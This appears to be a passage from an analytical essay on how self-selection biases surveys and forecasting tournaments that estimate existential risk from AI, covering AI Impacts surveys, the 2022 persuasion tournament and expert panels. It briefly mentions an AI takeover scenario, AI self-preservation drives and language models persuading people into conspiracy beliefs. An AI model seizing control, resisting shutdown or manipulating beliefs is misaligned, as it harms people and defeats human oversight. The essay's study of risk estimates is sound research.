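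On the extinction question, the median answer was 9% among people who had thought a lot and 5% among people who had thought little. This could reflect selection instead of better judgement, as Grace and colleagues say of the similar pattern in the first table.

#### What the equal median shows

Respondents who had thought little about the topic gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample. AI Impacts treats this as strong evidence that concerned researchers didn't cause the headline result. Someone who has barely thought about a topic is unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because of it, and probably wouldn't recognise the organisers either.

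This is a good answer to the charge that worried people responded in disproportionate numbers, but it doesn't address the possibility that sceptical people declined to respond. People who find the idea of superhuman machines silly have probably not thought about it much, which puts them in the uninterested group. They may also be the least willing to answer questions about the future of AI.

Suppose that 60% of uninterested researchers would put the risk at 1% and the other 40% would put it at 5%. If 8% of the first group and 15% of the second reply to the survey, 56% of those who reply will put the risk at 5%. The median reply will therefore be 5%, although the median among all uninterested researchers is 1%. If the median reply from interested researchers is also 5%, the survey will show no difference between the two groups, and both medians could be too high.

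To find out whether this happened, the organisers would need answers from uninterested people who hadn't wanted to take part.

### The $50 pilot

Before the main mailing in 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned about 1,000 addresses to be offered $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, and about 1,000 others to be offered nothing. It invited both groups on October 11. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group.

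A selection model needs this kind of experiment. If the unpaid volunteers had been more worried than the paid ones, that would have suggested that interest in the subject was leading people to respond. But Grace and colleagues don't report the response rate or the answers for each group. Only replies that arrived before the unpaid group heard about the money would give a clean comparison, and the main mailing followed just four days after the pilot began.

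Even complete data from those days would have settled little. Suppose 5% of the unpaid group and 10% of the paid group had answered by then, giving 50 and 100 replies. In the survey's preprint, Grace and colleagues report a standard deviation of 23 percentage points for answers to the first version of the extinction question. With that spread, the difference between the two groups' means would have a margin of error of about 8 points. Using that difference in the normal form of Heckman's selection model would give an estimate of the population mean with a margin of error of about 47 points.

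A larger experiment of the same kind would reduce the margins of error, but the estimate of the population mean would still be imprecise. If AI Impacts had split its whole list into paid and unpaid halves, with the same response rates, the margin of error would be about 2.6 points for the difference and about 16 points for the population mean.

We would probably learn more by paying fewer people a larger amount. AI Impacts suggests paying some respondents much more than $50 and estimating the effect. It puts the cost of the existing payments at around $100,000, which would pay 200 randomly chosen authors $500 each. If most of them answered, they would be close to the unselected comparison group that the survey lacks. Nobody has tested whether $500 would persuade researchers to take part if they think the exercise is nonsense.

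### The dispute over the response rate

Critics often object that 85% of the researchers didn't reply. AI Impacts answers that a 15% response rate is normal or even good for a survey of this kind. It cites an analysis of 199 online surveys, in which the median response rate was 26% but surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect about 10%. It also mentions a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, with a response rate of 4%.

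This comparison defends the organisers' competence better than it defends their results, since a normal response rate can still go with a large bias.

Earlier surveys don't suggest that low response rates go with high estimates. In 2016, AI Impacts had a somewhat higher response rate than in 2023 and found the same median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes. In 2019, a separate team surveyed authors from two of the same conferences, with a response rate of 20%, and found a median of 2%. AI Impacts surveyed authors from those two conferences in 2022, with a response rate of 17%, and again found a median of 5%. The organisers of the 2016 and 2019 surveys also compared the demographics of respondents and nonrespondents. Those comparisons have the same limits as the one in 2023.

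### Why people declined

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* names three researchers who were unhappy with the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them reflected the perspective of people who already fear an AI catastrophe. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it might happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, didn't respond because she generally ignores requests for work from strangers.

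Dietterich is an example of the selection that critics fear. Van Erven's case shows that the data include some people with strong objections to the survey. Mitchell's reason was unrelated to her opinion of the risk, though she suspected that reasons like hers would skew the survey toward junior people. The citation figures support her suspicion, but senior and junior respondents gave similar answers.

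Mitchell also objected that AI Impacts had not invited authors from the two main conferences on AI and ethics. If these researchers are less worried about extinction than other AI researchers, leaving them out raises the aggregate risk estimate, and neither a higher response rate nor a comparison with nonrespondents would reveal this bias. Whether they belong in the target population depends on whether "AI researchers" means people who build AI systems or everyone who studies them.

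Some criticism concerns the questions rather than the sample. Dietterich complained that some questions require respondents to assume that machines will outperform humans at everything, which not all researchers expect. Others pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organisations that worry about existential risk. AI Impacts replies that it would make little sense to spend so much on reducing nonresponse bias and then introduce it to please funders. That is a fair answer about the sample, but funders' influence on the choice of questions would be harder to rule out.

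For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take part a link to explain why. Of the tens of thousands of people it had contacted, 12 used the link. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research: advocacy for slowing down AI, and attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

AI Impacts takes this to suggest that opinion might explain about 10% of refusals, thinks the true figure is probably lower, and argues that even 10% would have little effect. The effect would indeed be small. With a response rate of 15%, a tenth of the nonrespondents is 8.5% of the population. If all of these people would have put the probability of extremely bad outcomes below 5%, and the other nonrespondents resembled the respondents, the share putting it at 5% or more would be 53% instead of 57.8%.

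To bring the share down to 50%, opinion would have to explain about 16% of refusals. The observed share is two out of 12, or 17%, but a sample this small is compatible with anything from 2% to 48%. The people who used the link also aren't a random sample of those who declined, because they chose to explain themselves, which people too busy for a survey often won't do.

The calculation also counts only people who deliberately refuse because of their views, but selection can be much less deliberate. A researcher who finds the subject mildly interesting may answer on a slow afternoon, while one who finds it mildly tiresome may leave the email for later and forget it. Both would truthfully say that they answer surveys when they have time.

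### An earlier attempt to reach nonrespondents

For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013, and response rates differed greatly between the groups. They drew the first two groups from conferences they had organised or hosted, so those people knew who was asking, but most people in the other two groups probably didn't.

| Group | Invited | Response rate | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
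|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 88 | 49% | 18% |
| Artificial general intelligence conferences | 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 10% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29% | 8% |

The groups with the highest response rates also gave the highest estimates. All the estimates assume that human-level machines will exist. The published average for all respondents is 18%. Weighting each group by the number of people invited lowers it to 12%, so a third of the original figure came from differences in response rates between the groups. This weighting doesn't correct for selection within the groups, which could be large in the Greek association, where only 10% of those invited responded.

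AI Impacts hid the subject of its survey so that sceptics wouldn't notice it, while Müller and Bostrom asked people to respond "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". Müller and Bostrom offered no money, but their response rate among the most-cited authors was nearly twice the 15% that AI Impacts got in 2023, perhaps because their questionnaire was so short.

Their follow-up was the right way to test for self-selection, but it was small. They drew 28 people at random from those who had not replied, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and got three answers. With so few answers, the result depends even on whether they are compared with the mean or the median. The one extra respondent from the philosophy conference expected a 50% chance of human-level machines nine years earlier than the group's mean, but 55 years later than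 its median.

The questionnaire also asked about existential catastrophe, but Müller and Bostrom don't say how the three late answers to that question compared with the others.

### Surveys of AI safety communities

In surveys of people who work on AI safety, most of the selection happened when they chose their jobs. Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey, sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, had a response rate of 38%, more than twice that of the 2023 survey of AI authors. The median answers to its two questions about existential risk from AI were 20% and 30%.

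Comparing respondents with nonrespondents, as AI Impacts did, would reveal nothing about researchers who considered such a job and decided the risk was too small to justify it, because they aren't among the 117.

Interviews with insiders can add further stages of selection. In 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including Geoffrey Irving, who put the chance of human extinction at about one half. SMARTmania reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, that those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. Palisade has also released only 12 of the 22 interviews it recorded. It acknowledges that the sample isn't representative, and the sample could not sensibly be reweighted, because each stage of selection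 depended on judgements that aren't recorded in any list of traits.

Surveys of safety communities do indicate how high estimates might be among the most interested respondents to the survey of AI authors. Suppose the 10.3% who had thought a great deal about the subject averaged 30% on the extinction question. Removing them would lower the 2023 mean from 16.2% to about 14.6%. If they averaged 50%, it would fall to about 12.3%. In either case, most of the concern in the survey comes from people who hadn't thought a great deal about the subject, and any large bias would have to come from differences between them and the 85% of authors who didn't reply.

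## Forecasting tournaments and panels

The 2023 survey of AI authors is missing the views of the 85% who did not reply. Forecasting tournaments have the same gap because all their participants volunteer, but organisers can recruit two groups by different routes and compare their answers to the same questions.

Let t be the probability that the evidence supports. A group's average is t + s + k, where s is the error from selection on opinion and k is the error from everything else, such as not knowing the subject. For groups A and B:

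A's average − B's average = (s of A − s of B) + (k of A − k of B)

Subtracting one group's average forecast from the other's cancels out the true value, so the gap alone can't show which group is closer to it. If specialists average 10% and generalists 2%, the evidence may support either figure, or even 1% if worried people were more likely to join both groups.

The comparison is more useful to a reader who has separate reasons to think that specialists overestimate the risk and generalists underestimate it, since the true risk would then lie between the two averages.

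### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants and 172 questions about nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and AI. Participants worked in four stages, partly in teams that exchanged written arguments.

The organisers could not reward forecasts about 2100 for accuracy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), they instead tried bonuses for people who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted the other participants' forecasts.

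The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Some accounts swap the two numbers, but the breakdown of experts by field adds up to 80: 32 in AI, 15 who studied long-run risks in general, 12 each in biological and nuclear risk, and 9 in climate.

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

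| Outcome by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

(In an interview with the institute's research director, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger at one point recalls 6% and 1% as the figures for AI. Those are the figures for all causes together.)

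The organisers describe the groups as furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. This is true in percentage points, but the ratio between the groups' extinction forecasts is nearly the same for both risks. If the gap on AI came mainly from worried people going into AI safety, we would expect the ratio for AI to be unusually large. The similar ratios suggest a more general difference between the groups, and participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. However, there were only 12 nuclear experts, so one or two different answers could have changed their median forecast a lot.

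### Who took part

To find experts, the organisers wrote to university departments, company laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest. Two analysts then judged their publications and work history, and the organisers offered places to those with the most expertise. This screening removed people who knew little, but knowledgeable people who had never applied were still missing.

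In the tournament, 42% of the experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. People often cite the 42% as the share of experts with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people treat existential risk as a priority. But it includes people who went to a meetup once out of curiosity and leaves out people who share the movement's views but never went. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had also worked more than 200 hours on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of superforecasters.

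The difference in attendance could explain the whole gap on AI only if attendees' estimates were about 8 percentage points higher than other people's in both groups. We get this figure by treating the medians as means and dividing the 2.6-point gap in AI forecasts by the 33-point difference in attendance. A difference of 8 points is possible, given how high estimates in AI safety are. But the 42% attendance figure covers all 80 experts, not just the 32 in AI, and adjusting for attendance would also remove the effect of anything attendees had learned about the risk.

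Self-selection continued after the tournament began. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The commenter suggested that joining was an odder choice for experts, who don't usually spend months forecasting, and that those who stayed may be unusually open to strange ideas. A personality test could check this. The commenter also proposed adding a third group of academics from unrelated fields, who would be giving up just as much of their time.

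Superforecasters are also a selected comparison group. They earned the title on questions unrelated to human extinction, which is an advantage because they weren't selected for worrying about AI. But they chose to enter a tournament about existential risk, and the process that identified them as superforecasters may favour people who expect little to change.

Suppose a forecaster answers ten independent questions about dramatic events, each of which has a 4% chance of happening. There is a 66% chance that none of them happens. If none does, someone who said 0.1% every time will outscore someone who correctly said 4%. Longer records reduce this problem, but records made of short-run questions contain few dramatic events. A tendency to give such events low probabilities could therefore have helped superforecasters do well on elections and ceasefires while also making their estimates of existential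 risk too low.

### Why the groups didn't converge

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that superforecasters and experts did not materially change each other's estimates in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. If the superforecasters' estimates had been low only because they hadn't heard the experts' arguments, the discussion should have raised those estimates.

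This is some evidence against the view that the gap came simply from a lack of information. It fits better with a difference in temperament or general outlook, which is the kind of difference self-selection would produce. But the discussion may have been too poor to test either explanation. Participants who commented on the announcement described hasty notes, large teams of mostly anonymous usernames, and replies that took more than a week, by which time one participant had forgotten the question. Half of the experts also left before they could persuade anyone. The institute later arranged longer exchanges between people chosen for their opposing views on AI.

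Karger and colleagues think participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions where they couldn't soon be proved wrong. As evidence, they report that the strongest proponents of AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. The same pattern would appear if these proponents believed the danger was decades away, so it doesn't show that they were biased.

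### Weighting by track record

An analyst could ignore how people came to the subject and weight their forecasts by how accurate they have been. The best-known method is the mathematician Roger Cooke's "classical model". The analyst first asks each expert some seed questions, whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn. The expert answers each with a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. If the expert is well calibrated, then in the long run 5% of the true values will fall below the 5th percentile, 45% in each of the two middle intervals, and 5% above the 95th percentile.

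The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss these shares by at least as much through bad luck. The analyst multiplies it by an information score, which is higher for narrower intervals, and uses the product as the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight.

Suppose two experts each answer 20 seed questions. The true values fall into the first expert's four intervals 1, 9, 9 and 1 times, which is exactly right and gives a calibration score of 1. They fall into the second expert's intervals 4, 6, 6 and 4 times, so that expert was too confident and scores about 0.006. If their intervals are equally narrow on average, the first expert gets roughly 170 times the weight of the second.

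The method requires no assumption about why anyone joined the field, but skill at the seed questions must carry over to the question of interest, so analysts try to choose seeds from the same subject. This is hard for existential risk. Three months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments are poorly suited to the subject because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-run proxies are hard to find.

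The tournament's first results allow a rough test. By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported the scores that September. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

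Accuracy was also almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of long-run risk, so weighting the estimates by track record would barely change their mean. This follows from the covariance formula for nonresponse bias, with weights in place of response propensities.

However, the data can't rule out a modest change. With 169 people, a correlation has a margin of error of about 0.15. If the weights' standard deviation equals their average and estimates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a correlation of 0.15 shifts the mean by 1.5 points, which matters for a risk that the median participant puts below 3%. A short test also makes real relationships look weaker. If chance accounts for three-quarters of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and risk estimates will show up as about 0.2.

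Individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that predicted no change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. If forecasters were weighted by these scores, the algorithm would deserve at least as much weight as a typical participant. But it would also put the probability of human extinction at zero, and its accuracy on questions about bioweapons doesn't justify believing that.

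The organisers' other measure of skill, how well people predict each other's forecasts, can be scored immediately. Participants who did best on it gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. But someone with unusual views will probably do badly on it, even if those views are right. Suppose five people put a risk at 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2% and 30%, and each assumes that others think somewhat as they do. The person who said 30% will make the worst guess about the median. Dropping that person lowers the mean from 6.9% to 1.1%, even if 30% is correct. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk did overestimate other people's long-range forecasts, but this doesn't show whether they misjudged the risk from AI.

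### Four questions about AI

The experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters. The table shows the average probability that each group had given to AI's gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 and to the actual results on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts).

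| | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. How strongly this favours the experts depends on whether the four outcomes were independent. If they were, we could multiply their likelihood ratios to get about 65. But all four happened because language models improved faster than expected, and a forecaster who foresaw that would have done well on every one. If we count them as one surprise, a typical ratio of about 2.8 is a better measure.

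A reader who initially gives each group a 50% chance of being the one to trust about AI would get an average extinction estimate of 1.7%. A likelihood ratio of 2.8 raises the experts' weight to 74% and the average to 2.3%. Even a ratio of 65 raises the average only to 3.0%, because a weighted average can't exceed the higher estimate, which is the experts' 3%.

This calculation assumes that the group that forecasts AI benchmarks more accurately also forecasts extinction more accurately. The climate questions give reason to doubt this. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts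 expected faster technological progress than superforecasters on both AI and climate, but were more accurate only on AI. The AI experts may have understood their subject better, or experts may expect fast progress in whatever they study.

The Olympiad question also favoured people who expected the event soon. It asked for the year in which AI would succeed, so it could be resolved by 2025 only if AI succeeded early. If AI had not succeeded by then, the question would still be open and the sceptics could not yet have received full credit.

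A better test would use questions on which worried and unworried people disagree, whichever group they belong to, but the tournament had few of these. Avital Morris, writing with the organisers, notes that the participants most and least concerned about AI often gave similar short-run forecasts, so we can't use the outcomes to decide which of them to believe. More results will arrive in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one.

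### Fast progress and concern

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic. Things they had predicted within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

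Some of the misses were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. The median AI researcher in the December 2024 survey did not expect AI to solve an open mathematical problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Most forecasters did correctly expect AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment by now.

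Todd's comparison adds to the evidence that superforecasters tend to underestimate AI progress, but these forecasts, like the four questions in the tournament, aren't independent. Todd's own early forecasts underestimated progress largely because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the previous year's faster trend would last. Anyone who expected it to last then looked right about benchmarks, revenue and mathematics together.

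Some of the worried forecasters have predicted AI progress very well so far. By one estimate that Todd cites, events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which very rapid progress leads to an AI takeover. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, who also scored well. They were recruited mainly through a newsletter and posts on X, so they were even more self-selected than the tournament's experts. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every job would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

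The self-selected forecasters' median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was a top score of 40% by the end of 2025. The actual score was 40.7%. Some months later Todd, who expected faster AI progress than most members of the institute's expert panel, forecast 32% for the end of 2026, but AI had reached 94% by September of that year. So people who volunteer out of interest in the subject can forecast parts of it better than a carefully assembled panel.

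The same 421 people were less accurate about how society would react. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers and advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological, chemical and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. The OpenAI question is one of the few about danger rather than ability that anyone has been able to score, and the worried group's forecast was too low.

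Within the group, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 forecast about as accurately as people who expected it later. This is a weak test of whether concern is related to accuracy, because it compares timelines and nearly everyone in the group was worried. Todd's results aren't a stronger test, because they measure how accurately groups forecast the speed of progress. The leaders of AI companies did well because they expected fast progress, which someone can do without expecting a disaster. Todd's results therefore bear on existential risk only as far as fast progress makes a catastrophe more likely.

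### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's current panel helps to separate those two beliefs because its members estimate risk at different speeds of progress. The institute started the panel in 2025 and surveys the same people repeatedly. It looked for people with professional standing in four fields, and the panel began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people in AI policy, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

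Recruiting experts by professional standing should select less for concern about extinction than advertising an existential risk tournament did. However, experts still chose whether to join, and the panel repeatedly asks for their time. Todd, who had publicly argued that human-level AI could arrive by 2030, joined in August 2025.

The institute weights the public's answers to match the US population and reports the experts' answers as plain medians. Weighting the experts by field would probably change little. Policy specialists make up 35% of the experts. If they averaged 10% on some risk and everyone else averaged 5%, the experts' average would be 6.8%, and giving the four fields equal weight would lower it to 6.3%. The fields also hardly differed in the panel's early rounds. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of fields on questions about AI progress, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant,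 compared with about 5% expected by chance.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from the uncertainty that individual experts express about their own answers. Self-selection can bias the panel's forecasts only through the disagreement between experts.

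In the ninth round, in May and June 2026, the median expert gave these probabilities that AI would directly cause the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures let a reader correct for forecasters' tendency to underestimate progress without deciding whether worried people are right about the danger. If a reader treats every future as either slow or rapid and gives rapid progress a 20% chance, the estimate for 2100 is 3.6%. If the reader raises that chance to 60% after reading Todd, it becomes 6.8%. However fast progress turns out to be, the estimate stays below 10% unless the reader also thinks the median expert underestimates the danger of a rapid future.

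If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The experts in the 2022 tournament gave 20% for a catastrophe of the same size, without assuming rapid progress. The newer figure is lower even though it came after four years in which AI kept surpassing forecasts. The way the two groups were assembled could explain the difference, although the tournament's experts also included specialists in nuclear war and pandemics, who may know of dangers that AI experts overlook.

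Superforecasters do not appear more sceptical than experts about smaller disasters. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median superforecaster gave it a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the public 35%. In the tournament, superforecasters and experts also differed less on catastrophe (by a factor of about two) than on extinction (about six). The two groups seem to disagree less about whether things will go badly wrong than about whether humanity would fail to recover. However, only the outcomes of smaller disasters could be included in anyone's track record.

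### Percentages and odds

All of these figures depend on how people express small probabilities. The tournament's organisers also surveyed the public about extinction and varied the format of the question. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million, roughly 750,000 times lower, when they answered in odds of the form "1 in X".

Reweighting can't correct an error caused by the answer format. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest answers, so if everyone who answers in percentages gives at least 1%, no set of weights will produce an estimate as low as 1 in 15 million. A perfect response rate wouldn't help either, because the format affects everyone who answers.

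The cause isn't certain. People may associate percentages with ordinary events, such as a candidate winning an election, and odds with lotteries. The two versions also included different examples of known probabilities. A commenter on the announcement suspected that the many very unlikely examples in the odds version had lowered people's answers.

The effect is probably smaller among the tournament's participants. An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity, argued that most of the experts had already formed views on these risks and that superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The commenter who had raised the problem answered that, because the starting point was six orders of magnitude, even a much smaller effect could be enormous.

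Even a tenfold effect could change the comparison between the groups. If asking for odds lowered the experts' estimates of extinction from AI tenfold and left the superforecasters' unchanged, the experts would be at 0.3% and the superforecasters at 0.38%. The gap that people attribute to knowledge or self-selection would nearly disappear. The institute could test for such an effect by randomly assigning half of its current panel to each format and giving both halves the same examples.

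## Studies of whether engagement with the subject changes people's estimates

Correcting an aggregate forecast for forecasters' interest in existential risk removes bias if people studied the subject because their estimates were already high. But if studying the subject raised their estimates, the correction discards what they learned.

### Assigning people to study

Researchers could separate these explanations by deciding who studies the subject. They would ask a random sample of AI researchers for an estimate, then assign a random half to spend several months studying existential risk while the other half carried on as usual. Everyone would then give a second estimate. News about AI would reach both halves, so the difference in how much their estimates changed would measure the effect of study.

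Suppose AI researchers average 5% and specialists in existential risk average 20%. If the researchers assigned to study the subject finish at 12% and the others stay at 5%, study accounts for 7 points of the 15-point gap. The other 8 points come from selection, which includes any tendency of future specialists to find the arguments more persuasive than other people do. The 12% figure is then the one to use for what informed but unselected researchers believe. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 15 points, an experiment with 140 people in each half would have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect.

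Even a clear result wouldn't prove that the assigned researchers had learned something true. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that conversations with an AI reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect is much weaker if the AI has to avoid evidence and reasoned counterargument. Although this suggests that people change their minds by learning, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) shows that similar conversations can also talk people into such theories.

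Each existing study lacks part of the ideal design. Some assign people at random but take only minutes of their time, while the longer ones follow people who chose the subject or whom the organisers picked for their opinions.

### A few minutes of reading

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three randomised experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines, with short lead texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, and a control group read none. The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. On a 10-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

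Since participants came from a paid online panel, interest in existential risk probably had little influence on who took part. The effect is therefore good evidence that exposure can raise concern among people who didn't seek it out. But five headlines contain hardly any argument, so they probably raised concern mostly by reminding people of the danger.

Longer texts can also change opinions. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned Americans to read different packets of articles about AI. The 97 people in the final sample who read about AI's catastrophic risks changed their views substantially. The survey covered matters such as losing control of AI and the value of safety testing, so it didn't measure how much anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction changed.

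AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 members of the American public, who estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument for the danger, and estimated it again. In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points, from 24%.

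One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, simply that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People found it about as compelling as the real arguments, but it was among the least effective at raising estimates. The least effective was the argument from expert opinion, which was that experts give extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%. A commenter suggested that people who had started with higher estimates lowered them towards the experts' figure.

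AI Impacts' first poll listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on average. The direction of the effect therefore depended on what people read, so the choice of reading list could also matter a lot in a longer experiment.

### Familiarity among AI experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field randomly assigned people with training or professional experience in machine learning to read one of four short texts. Three warned of dangers from advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 of the 111 respondents got past the reading, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate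 effect.

The survey's better-known finding, that the least concerned experts knew least about AI safety, is based on questions about particular concepts. One is instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Experts who were more familiar with it were less likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI (correlation −0.23). Another is scalable oversight, which refers to ways of supervising systems more capable than humans. Of the experts who knew this term, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of those who knew it less well.

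If unfamiliarity causes scepticism, as Field suggests, researchers who aggregate forecasts should give extra weight to people who know the concepts. If scepticism instead keeps people from learning the concepts, weighting by familiarity would add to the self-selection bias.

Experts can also know an argument without knowing the term for it. Most of Field's respondents were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", yet 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs. Other experts could have considered the idea carefully and rejected it without learning the term.

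Field's recruitment method could explain most of the correlation. Most of the 1,090 people Field emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. But Field also invited about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and fellows of the Cambridge programme on AI safety that funded the survey. Safety researchers made up 9% of respondents, or about ten people at most, and most of them were these fellows.

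The ten safety researchers in the sample can have a large effect on the correlation. On a five-point scale of agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks, they averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Suppose they also rated their familiarity with instrumental convergence two points higher than everyone else did, and familiarity had a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The correlation between familiarity and agreement across the whole sample would then be about −0.19, even if the two were unrelated within each of the three groups. Field could check this by recalculating the correlation for academics alone.

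Engagement with the subject is probably related to people's estimates outside safety research too. In the 2023 survey of AI authors, the median estimate was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the subject and 5% among those who had thought little about it. This difference is small compared with the gap between AI authors and safety specialists.

### An hour at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about AI that Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The talk lasted about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned Soares and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

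Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience at a public event before and after it, and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Before the event, these 89 gave an average probability of 50.5% that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

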